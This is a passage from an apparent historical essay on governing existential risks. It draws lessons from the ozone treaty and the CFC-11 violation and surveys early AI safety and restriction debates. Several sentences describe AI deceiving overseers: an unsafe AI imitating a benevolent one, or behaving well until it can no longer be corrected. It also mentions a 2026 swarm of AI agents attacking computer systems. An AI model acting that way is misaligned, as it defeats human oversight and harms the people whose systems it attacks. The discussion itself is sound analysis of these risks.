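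Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. CFCs had themselves come into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia, so this was the second time the industry had solved one problem with a substitute that caused another.

The negotiators also made a serious mistake about feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. They exempted these because they expected only about 0.5% to escape and thought production would decline. According to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6% escapes, and feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years,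 though governments still have time to correct the mistake.

### The CFC-11 violation

Governments reported that CFC production had ended by the start of 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking, but scientists expected atmospheric levels of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, to fall faster from then on. Instead, by 2013 they were falling more slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and his colleagues announced that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making the gas again. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* describes this as the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

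The researchers could detect it because CFC-11 lasts for years and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Two networks measured the gas at a total of 13 remote sites. Scientists knew roughly how fast it breaks down, so they could estimate emissions from the change in its concentration. Stations in eastern Asia also picked up plumes of polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace many of these to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

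China then stepped up inspections and enforcement. NOAA (2021) estimated global emissions at about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012, 70,000 in the years of the violation and 52,000 in 2019, each give or take 10,000. Scientists had feared that continued cheating could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The delay was probably about a year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023), though gas still trapped in new foam could lengthen it.

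Eastern China accounted for only about 60% of the fall in emissions, with a wide margin of error, and gaps in the monitoring network kept researchers from identifying the other sources. The treaty's compliance system did not find the cheating. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, explain that the system expects governments to report their own violations, and a committee then looks for an "amicable solution". The measurements came from scientists and individual governments working outside the treaty, and Solomon and her colleagues wanted to make regular monitoring part of the treaty.

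The global ozone monitoring network is shrinking, as the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). A few years of data would be a poor substitute for long-term monitoring, because the size of the ozone hole depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

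### When one breach is enough

About five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the announcement that someone was violating the treaty. The treaty could survive this delay because each tonne of CFC-11 does only a little damage. Bostrom draws a contrast with self-replicating weapons, which a ban would have to stop every time.

Suppose 20 countries that pollute equally sign a treaty, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying in any given year. If a country that cheats goes back to its old level of pollution, the treaty will still prevent, on average, 95% of the pollution that full compliance would prevent, a result most environment ministers would welcome. But the chance that at least one country cheats that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

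If a single breach would kill everyone, such a treaty would only postpone the disaster. The chance of getting through ten years without a breach would be about 1 in 29,000. To keep the ten-year risk down to 1%, each country's chance of cheating in any year could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. No real ban is known to come close to this. Sandberg reviewed bans on technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and concluded that none had been watertight.

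The calculation assumes that countries cheat independently, but they would often cheat at the same time, perhaps because a war had started or because one had caught another cheating. Suppose that nobody cheats in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth each country has a 50% chance of cheating. Each country still complies 95% of the time, but the yearly chance of at least one breach falls to about 10%. If the countries always complied or cheated together, the chance would be 5%.

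Uneven reliability can have the opposite effect. If nineteen countries are perfectly reliable and one is certain to cheat, the average compliance rate is still 95%, but a breach is certain. The 64% figure is therefore not robust, but none of the alternatives is reassuring if a breach would cause extinction.

The calculation also leaves out detection. If inspectors could find and stop nine breaches in ten before they did any harm, the yearly chance of a harmful breach would fall from 64% to about 10%. Detection helps only if inspectors can act before the damage becomes irreversible. Five years was fast enough for CFC-11, but would be too slow to stop a replicator that could spread around the world in weeks. A large AI training run falls between the two, because the data centre is hard to hide but the finished model is easy to copy.

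A third assumption, that every breach is fatal, matters most for AI. Suppose instead that each breach has a 1% chance of ending humanity. With no treaty and all 20 countries going ahead, the yearly risk would be about 18%. With 95% compliance it would be about 1%, which is still appalling, but the treaty would have removed most of the danger. Bostrom's contrast is therefore a strong argument against relying on an imperfect ban when one release would almost certainly kill everyone, but a much weaker argument against restricting a technology when most violations would probably do no lasting harm.

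The same calculation applies to safety research. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of applying a safety method correctly, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them fails. Research can avoid this problem if it produces a defence that protects people even from careless developers, or a safe design so cheap and useful that nobody wants the dangerous one. The replacements for CFCs came close to the second, although some factories in China evidently still chose to use CFCs.

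### The limits of trial and error

The ozone treaty developed by trial and error. Governments made small cuts, found they were not enough, and made larger ones. They missed the feedstock leaks but still have time to deal with them. Most pollution control works like this, because it is very hard to know in advance how much of a chemical the environment can absorb or what a cut will cost.

Responding to damage after it appears works only if people notice it in time and survive, so Bostrom thought this approach futile against existential risks. He also warned against taking too much comfort from humanity's survival so far. Even if sudden disasters had wiped out life on most planets like Earth, anyone able to study their own planet's history would live on one that had escaped. A long record without extinction is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a factory's long record without a fire.

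Other difficulties are familiar from environmental policy. A country that pays to reduce an existential risk gets only a small share of the benefit, as does a country that cuts its carbon emissions, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born. So Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out every environmental tool. For example, he suggested a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews, much like environmental impact assessments, of potentially hazardous physics experiments before they take place.

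Small failures can also teach people about large ones. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems in 2026 did little damage but changed Amodei's view of the danger. This works only if the small failures come first and resemble the large one. An AI system that behaved well until people could no longer correct it would give no such warning.

### The dispute over precaution

If waiting for the damage is too dangerous, people have to act on incomplete evidence. Environmental law already had a rule for this, the precautionary principle, but people have meant quite different things by it.

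The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which more than 170 governments adopted in 1992. It is mild, because it rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay only where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, and it calls only for "cost-effective measures". Governments had already taken a similar approach when they signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled whether CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

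The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in January 1998, goes further than the Rio wording. It applies to any activity that threatens human health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible, and it does not limit precautions to cost-effective ones. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A government following the Rio wording could require safety tests of an AI model before anyone had proved it dangerous, whereas under the Wingspread wording the developer would have to show that the model was safe, which is close to a licensing system.

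In *The Big Down* (2003), the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials because almost nobody had studied what such tiny particles do to the body or the environment. It also opposed any work on molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society had assessed it. The campaign combined a fairly ordinary worry about toxic particles with a much more speculative fear of self-replicating machines.

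The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into the matter. In their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), they found no evidence that self-replicating nanorobots would be possible in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems. They took the risks of nanoparticles seriously but did not support a general moratorium. They recommended treating chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, with their own safety tests, and avoiding releases into the environment as far as possible. They also wanted to ban the use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

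This answer was sensible for particles. It was also precautionary, because it restricted a particular use before anyone had shown it to be harmful. It settled less about the machines. Nobody knew how to build one in 2004, which was a good reason not to halt research then, but the answer gave no guidance on what to do if somebody learned how. Governments did not adopt the moratorium.

In 2004 the philosopher Max More, who had called relinquishment a fantasy, proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They should account for the harm a restriction would do, including the benefits people would lose, and rely on science rather than popular fears. He also wanted to prioritize immediate threats over distant ones, and more certain threats over less certain ones.

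Much of this is good advice for regulating food additives, but the ranking of threats causes trouble with existential risks, because the disaster has never happened and the evidence for it will always look uncertain beforehand. More's principle also gives extra weight to irreversible harm, which would move these risks up the ranking, but it does not settle how to weigh a very uncertain threat against a completely irreversible one, which is the case that divides people over AI.

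The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle for a different reason. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that it forbids action and inaction alike, because both carry risks. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but some people die while they wait for good ones. Giving up nuclear power avoids nuclear accidents but may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and ignore others.

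Sunstein's objection applies to superintelligence. Building it might kill everyone, so a strict reading of the precautionary principle forbids it. But Bostrom thought superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, and he also counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster. A strict reading might therefore also forbid a decision never to build it. The objection has less force against a temporary halt, which gives up much less, and hardly any against the Rio wording, which requires no particular action. Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

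Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, preferred to express the risk of catastrophe in dollars. His *Catastrophe* (2004) discussed the remote possibility of a particle accelerator creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. For the sake of argument, he put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion and the chance of the accident at 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, which one can compare with the value of the experiments.

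Posner knew that nobody could reliably estimate such a probability, so he also ran the calculation backwards. If a government will spend no more than $6 million a year to remove a risk of extinction, then at his valuation it is acting as though the chance were at most 1 in 100 million a year. This makes officials state what they must believe to justify spending so little, though it doesn't reveal the true risk. He also wanted a federal board to review research projects in hazardous fields and forbid those that posed an undue risk to human survival.

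On his valuation, a 1% chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $6 trillion. That would justify a great deal of spending on safety research, or a very costly restriction. Choosing between them would also require knowing how much each would reduce the risk, which the calculation does not show.

### Cleaner technology or restraint

Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, thought that environmentalists had the wrong remedy even for environmental problems. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that molecular machines could manufacture goods without pollution, break down toxic waste and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected solar panels built with nanotechnology to meet the world's energy needs from a small fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth. On this view, slowing technology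 down would prolong the dirty stage of industry.

Environmentalists had heard such promises before, and the ETC Group compared the claims for nanotechnology with the early claims for biotechnology. In *Nanotechnology, climate and energy* (2010), Friends of the Earth argued that the energy used to make nanomaterials could cancel out much of the expected saving. A cleaner process can also be cheaper, so people may use it more. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

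Bill McKibben, who had written one of the first popular books on global warming, questioned whether people needed the technologies at all. In *Enough* (2003) he argued that rich societies already had most of what a good life requires and could choose to stop before redesigning their children or building machines that surpassed them. He pointed to the Amish, who decide case by case which inventions to adopt. Their example shows that a community can turn down a useful technology, but they don't have to worry about being conquered by a rival community that adopts it.

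The ozone treaty supports part of each side's case. Better chemicals did more than appeals to use fewer refrigerators could have, as the transhumanists would expect. But the market did not replace CFCs by itself, and one replacement damaged the climate until governments restricted it too. The transhumanist argument also works best for technologies that are clearly cleaner and cannot end the world. Nanotechnology was expected to be clean but also capable of destroying the biosphere, so its environmental benefits alone could not settle how fast to develop it.

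### AI agreements and environmental treaties

Since 2023 several proposals for international control of AI have cited the ozone treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while its member countries halt such work everywhere else. It cites the phase-out of CFCs as an example of the world agreeing to give up a dangerous product. But CFC makers could sell the replacements, whereas AI companies would lose their most valuable work to an institution they did not own, so they would probably resist much harder than DuPont did.

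*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies three conditions behind the success of the Montreal Protocol: a clear scientific consensus on the risk, available alternatives, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. Consensus on the risk from AI is weak, with informed estimates of the chance of extinction ranging from negligible to about 50%. This disagreement may not prevent a treaty on AI, because governments signed the ozone treaty while important scientific questions were still open, although they could cite measurements of the ozone hole as evidence.

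The nearest thing to an alternative is narrow AI, systems built for a particular job such as designing drugs. These might supply many of the benefits with less danger, but they would not satisfy a company that wants software able to do any office job, or an army that wants an advantage over every rival. Money could help with the third condition, for instance by giving poorer countries access to safe models in return for joining, but the countries that matter most now are rich.

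The same paper argues that AI is harder to govern than the climate because it moves faster, involves more diverse actors and gives competitors more immediate advantages. Speed is the most serious problem. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, governments signed the treaty 13 years later, and production did not officially end worldwide until 2010. Amodei's forecast for a dangerous swarm of AI agents was 6 to 12 months. The number of actors is less clearly a disadvantage, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while greenhouse gases come from nearly every household and business.

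Negotiators of an AI treaty would also need a quantity to measure. Under the ozone treaty, countries calculate their production, consumption and trade in each group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone the chemicals can destroy, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used to train a model. Inspectors could measure that, but better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. AI training also leaves no trace that mixes through the atmosphere, where a few distant stations could detect it.

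Some proposals draw on only the scientific part of environmental policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, among the models that scholars have suggested for AI, alongside aviation and nuclear bodies. An equivalent panel could help governments agree on how large the danger is. But the IPCC does not restrict emissions, and they kept rising for decades after it began its work in 1988.

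*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) refers to both the Montreal Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, and also deals with how countries leave an agreement. Both environmental treaties let a member withdraw after an initial period by giving a year's notice. The Paris Agreement imposes no penalty for leaving, and the United States has left it twice, whereas a country that left the Montreal Protocol would face the trade restrictions on non-members. An AI agreement could copy this by denying advanced chips to countries outside it, but the threat would work only until those countries could make their own.

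## Safety research becomes the favoured response to advanced AI, 2001 to 2015

The AI treaties proposed in the 2020s went against two decades of opinion among the people most worried about AI. Most of these people had assumed that governments could not stop the technology, and that the way to survive it was to learn to make it safe.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and later campaigned for a halt to advanced AI, but it originally aimed to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, partly out of fear of nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky had forecast a nanotechnological catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, with at least a 70% chance of human extinction, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope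 of preventing grey goo*. He also assumed that a superintelligence would turn out well. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled thinking it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

By the following year, Yudkowsky was treating safety as a design problem. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would stop working as the AI improved. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so safety had to come from its motives. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

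The institute answered Joy directly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). The paper gave two reasons for not restricting AI as he had proposed. A well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war. These potential benefits, along with the competitive advantage, would also make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The paper did not examine any particular treaty, or show that research could succeed without one.

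Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed seeking guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, since nobody can guarantee what will happen when it acts. An engineer who inspects a chess program cannot prove that it will beat the world champion, but can confirm that it searches for winning moves. The AI would also have to keep its aims when it rewrote its own code. They were fairly hopeful about this, and compared the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. The hard part was giving the AI the right aims to begin with, since human values are complicated and people cannot simply write them down. Testing would be of limited help, because an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was too powerful to stop.

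The institute was too small to do all this work, so it hoped to start research programmes that others would continue. One would study AI designs that keep stable goals, and another would study the emulation of human brains. It also wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race, which the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

### How many people have to cooperate

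Yudkowsky had explained why he preferred research to political action in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He classified strategies by the amount of cooperation they need:

- A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if one person or small group defects.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the United Nations.
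- A local strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to accomplish a specific task.

He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a lot of luck, and history books make them look more successful than they are by leaving out most of the movements that failed. Raising $100 million for a research programme is also difficult, but he thought it vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world. On this scheme, speeding up a good technology usually takes only local action, while slowing a dangerous one takes a majority and giving it up tends to take everyone.

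Yudkowsky thought a strategy that was easy to carry out might still not be enough, depending on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones, ordinary politics might suffice. Legislators could, for example, require developers to publish their safety methods or penalize those whose systems caused harm. But if one AI could destroy humanity whatever the friendly ones did, and no AI could stop people from building more, every developer would have to succeed every time. Yudkowsky thought humanity would then be doomed, because some developer would eventually fail.

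He expected instead that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability would determine whether humanity survived. It could kill everyone if it was hostile, or prevent any later AI from doing so if it was friendly. Somebody would therefore have to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first attempt and before anyone less careful finished.

Yudkowsky compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material layer by layer. When each fission triggered an average of 1.0006 further fissions, the reaction began to double every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. The doubling was slow only because a few of the neutrons emerge about ten seconds late. Without these delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI might likewise improve slowly for years until each improvement led,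 on average, to slightly more than one further improvement. The analogy explains how steady work could produce a sudden jump, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold, or that one developer would cross it far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky still recommended preparing for a sudden jump, because a plan made for the harder case should also cover the easier one. If AI turned out to advance slowly, researchers could switch to making most systems friendly. This is sound engineering advice, but it is less convincing as political advice. By his own account, a political movement takes decades to build, so people who wait to see how fast AI advances may start one too late.

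His local strategy also depends on what others do. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, so a careful team can finish first only if it is much better than its rivals or if something slows them down, and slowing them down is a majoritarian task.

Yudkowsky did not want governments to restrict the use of supercomputers for AI. He doubted the benefit, since laptops would soon be as powerful, and expected AI researchers to fight any such rule. He thought AI differed from nuclear weapons because computers were everywhere and only knowledge was missing. But he said he would not bother to oppose the rule either, because Friendly AI would come from understanding rather than brute force, so its developers would not need the biggest machines. More computing power would mainly help people build an AI they did not understand.

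He also worried that the field would perfect techniques, such as neural networks, whose decisions nobody could explain, and then find them useless for building a friendly system. Developers have largely taken the route he feared, training enormous neural networks in data centres. This made his preferred kind of research harder to apply. It also weakened his and Bostrom's cases against restriction, because data centres are hard to hide.

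### A survey of the alternatives

By 2014 there were enough proposals to fill a long review. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Sotala worked at MIRI and so was not a neutral reviewer, but the review covered many ideas the institute had not favoured.

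For regulation, they described review boards like those that oversee medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. They considered Grant Wilson's plan the most detailed. He proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate a line of research, or temporarily prohibit it, once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern". Enforcement might require mass surveillance. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had suggested that AI systems could act as inspectors, with access to a country's secrets but permission to report only violations.

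Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious obstacles to regulating AGI. Nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary software, and developers who thought the danger exaggerated might follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. A country that believed its rival was close to AGI might launch a nuclear attack to stop it. They still supported regulation in general because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work and accepted that perhaps none would.

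Sotala and Yampolskiy's section on regulation also included proposals to fund safe AGI, some of which were meant to replace regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis wanted the government to pay for safety research and leave AI development alone. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested funding teams as a venture capitalist would, by backing the promising ones and dropping those that made little progress. Others recommended open-source development. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves endorsed more funding for research into safe AGI as "the primary solution".

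They did not separately judge Bostrom's idea of differential progress, but they explained why it is hard to apply. Improving communication networks, for instance, might give a hostile AI more machines to take over, or it might make the networks more resistant to attack. People also disagreed about whether to build AGI early, while primitive hardware would keep progress gradual, or to wait until somebody knew which designs were safe.

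Relinquishment fared worst of the proposals Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed, and they did not consider it viable. McKibben had offered several precedents for giving up a technology, including China's abandonment of ocean voyages in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither had lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They also thought CFCs were a weak precedent, because CFCs had reasonable substitutes and AGI probably would not. They knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good.

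The verdict is about relinquishment "for good", so it hardly applies to a ban that would last only until society had found solutions, which the review also mentioned. The discussion of hardware also deserved more attention than it got. The essayist Gwern Branwen had pointed out that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported this in a sentence and rejected it along with the rest of relinquishment.

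Their preference for research is also hard to reconcile with the condition they set at the start, that a solution must ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe or that the unsafe ones cannot do much harm. Research alone cannot meet that condition, since careless developers may ignore a safe design. Meeting it would take a law or a friendly AI powerful enough to police the others, and the second option depends on Yudkowsky's assumption about the first AI.

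### The great downside dilemma

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, noted in a review of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that such risks received modest attention (Baum 2009). In *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* (2014), he considered technologies that could greatly improve human life but might fail so badly that civilization would not survive. He described the choice without favouring either response in advance. People can use the technology and accept that risk, or do without it and put up with the problems it would have solved.

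His historical examples were the first atomic test and sending messages to extraterrestrials. The newer technologies he discussed included AGI and stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might spare people the worst of global warming, but if a war or other disaster interrupted it, temperatures would rise again very quickly.

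Baum thought the answer to the dilemma depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad life would be without the technology. A society facing extreme warming has more reason to risk geoengineering than one that has already cut its emissions. Some valuable technologies, such as fusion power and sustainable building design, do not pose the dilemma, so pursuing them can make it easier to refuse a dangerous one.

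The atomic test shows how research can help. Before the test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, which largely removed that particular dilemma. But the calculation was a safeguard only if the project's leaders would have cancelled the test had the answer been different. Safety research on AI likewise depends on somebody being willing to stop development if the results are bad.

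### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do, but not for a halt or even for regulation. Thousands of people signed, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind.

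An accompanying document listed the research they had in mind. Some of it concerned jobs, law and ethics. The technical part covered verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether the specification is what people wanted), security against attack, and control (whether people can correct a system after it starts to go wrong). Musk gave $10 million, and later that year the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

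The letter made concern about AI respectable among people who built it, which the Singularity Institute had not managed to do in fifteen years. It succeeded partly because a company could sign it and carry on exactly as before. The letter's organizers were not opposed to restriction in principle, and in July 2015 they published another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

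### The argument from neglect

Supporters of safety research also argued that it was good value for money. When few people work on a problem, a donor can fund the best projects, which in a crowded field would already have money. Few people were working on AI safety. Yudkowsky reported in 2007 that he had searched the technical literature and found mainly short, non-technical, unconnected papers. The main exception was a passage in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook.

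Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism later estimated that about $1.75 million was spent on AI safety research in 2014. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a budget of about $8 billion that year. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, put worldwide climate investment at $391 billion, more than 200,000 times the AI figure.

The gap then narrowed. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went to reducing the gravest risks from AI in 2020, when climate finance was about $630 billion a year, roughly 13,000 times as much. Climate finance had reached $1.9 trillion by 2023. Later totals for AI safety are harder to establish, because companies do much of the work and seldom publish its cost, but the UK's AI Security Institute alone had about £66 million a year by 2025.

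These ratios exaggerate the neglect. Most climate finance pays for solar farms, power lines and electric cars, from which investors expect a return, while the AI figures cover mostly research and advocacy. Philanthropy is a fairer comparison. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave $6 billion to $10 billion in 2020 to limit climate change, 120 to 200 times the AI safety figure.

Showing that a neglected cause is an effective use of money requires an assumption about how progress depends on spending. A common assumption is that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Total benefit is then k ln S, where S is spending and k reflects how important and how solvable the problem is, and the value of one more dollar is k/S. On the 2020 philanthropic figures, an extra dollar for AI safety does more good than one for the climate if k for AI safety is more than about 1/120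 of k for the climate. Anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction, and that research has a reasonable chance of preventing it, will conclude that k for AI safety is well above that threshold.

But a field may be empty because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case more money will not help much. Posner, for instance, thought that efforts on AI risk could wait while people gathered more information. Sotala and Yampolskiy had a good reply, which was that early research might show whole classes of AI design to be unsafe before companies had invested heavily in them.

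The assumption about doubling may also be wrong. Yudkowsky defined a local strategy as one that gets over the threshold of a specific task. If a safe design would take $1 billion of work and nothing less would help, a donor to a field that spends $2 million a year achieves nothing unless many others follow. Each dollar would then be less valuable in a neglected field. Early grants make more sense if they attract other people to the field, as the Singularity Institute hoped its research programmes would.

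The neglect of safety research was not a reason to prefer it to restriction, because work on restriction was neglected too. In 2014 hardly anyone was paying for research on how to regulate or inspect advanced AI.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

The most awkward objection to funding safety research is that it may hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. This objection applied to the Singularity Institute from the beginning, because a theory of how an AI can safely improve itself is partly a theory of how to build such an AI. Safety methods can also make AI more useful, and so more profitable.

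The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated a version in 2017, partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 intensified competition among AI companies. Christiano replied in 2023 that the work had not accelerated AI very much, since other developers would soon have found ways around the same obstacle. He also argued that researchers needed to master simple methods before they could study harder problems. The first claim is plausible but impossible to check, and capabilities researchers can make the same argument about their own work.

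Another reply is that funders can pick research that helps safety much more than it helps capabilities. This applies differential progress to individual projects, and it requires a way to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues tested whether this is possible in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On several of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Other benchmarks did not follow capability, which suggests that funders can make the distinction, but they cannot rely on the "safety" label to do so.

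Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and Joel Pitt answered the objection more boldly, arguing that some acceleration might be good. They reasoned that AGI built on primitive hardware would improve slowly and give people time to respond. That would be true only if hardware stayed scarce. Once AI became profitable, companies bought far more computing power, so starting early did not guarantee gradual improvement.

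Researchers can also keep dangerous findings to themselves. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of essays on strategy, raised the question of which problems were too dangerous to discuss openly, and in 2018 MIRI decided not to publish most of its new research by default. Secrecy limits how much safety work helps careless developers, but it also stops other researchers from finding mistakes in the work and developers from adopting its safety methods.

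## Whether restrictions can hold: arguments and the historical record, 2009 to 2024

Many people who favored safety research assumed that nobody could hold back a useful technology for long. Philosophers argued for this assumption between 2009 and 2024, and earlier bans offer a rough check on their arguments. Several of those bans have lasted for decades, though often because few people wanted what they prohibited.

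### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated the pessimistic view of restrictions precisely as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funders can affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does, because general progress will eventually make even a neglected line of research so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

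Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as the rest of science continued. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second.

Sandberg accepts that the conjecture is false if taken literally. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks the important question is whether people could build something once somebody wanted it. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. Sandberg adds that the machinists of Babbage's day could probably have made it. The example also shows that a feasible invention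 can go unbuilt for more than a century and a half without anyone banning it.

It is hard to see what evidence could refute the conjecture. Whenever people give up a technology, a believer can say that it will still be developed later. The conjecture also includes no dates, so it is consistent with a ban that lasts 200 years, which might be enough time for safety researchers to finish their work.

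### The unilateralist's curse

A separate argument is that somebody might go ahead even if nearly everyone thought it unwise, because the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone. Suppose that ten research groups are each considering a project that would do great harm. All ten mean well, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a chance of about 65% that at least one goes ahead.

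Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a general model in which each of N agents estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Let V be the true value, which is negative, and F the cumulative distribution function of the errors. A single agent then acts by mistake with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about 50% of the time.

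One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have released them, but it took only one. Thomas Austin imported a few in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

The remedy is for agents to defer to the group, by voting or by following an institution's rules. Agents who cannot communicate should demand more evidence before acting, and still more as their number grows. The paper calls this the principle of conformity.

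As with treaty violations, the risk is lower if mistakes tend to coincide, as they may when all ten groups read the same papers. But the model assumes that everyone is trying to do good. A company that expects to profit may go ahead even if it suspects that the project is harmful, so the model could underestimate the risk for commercial technologies.

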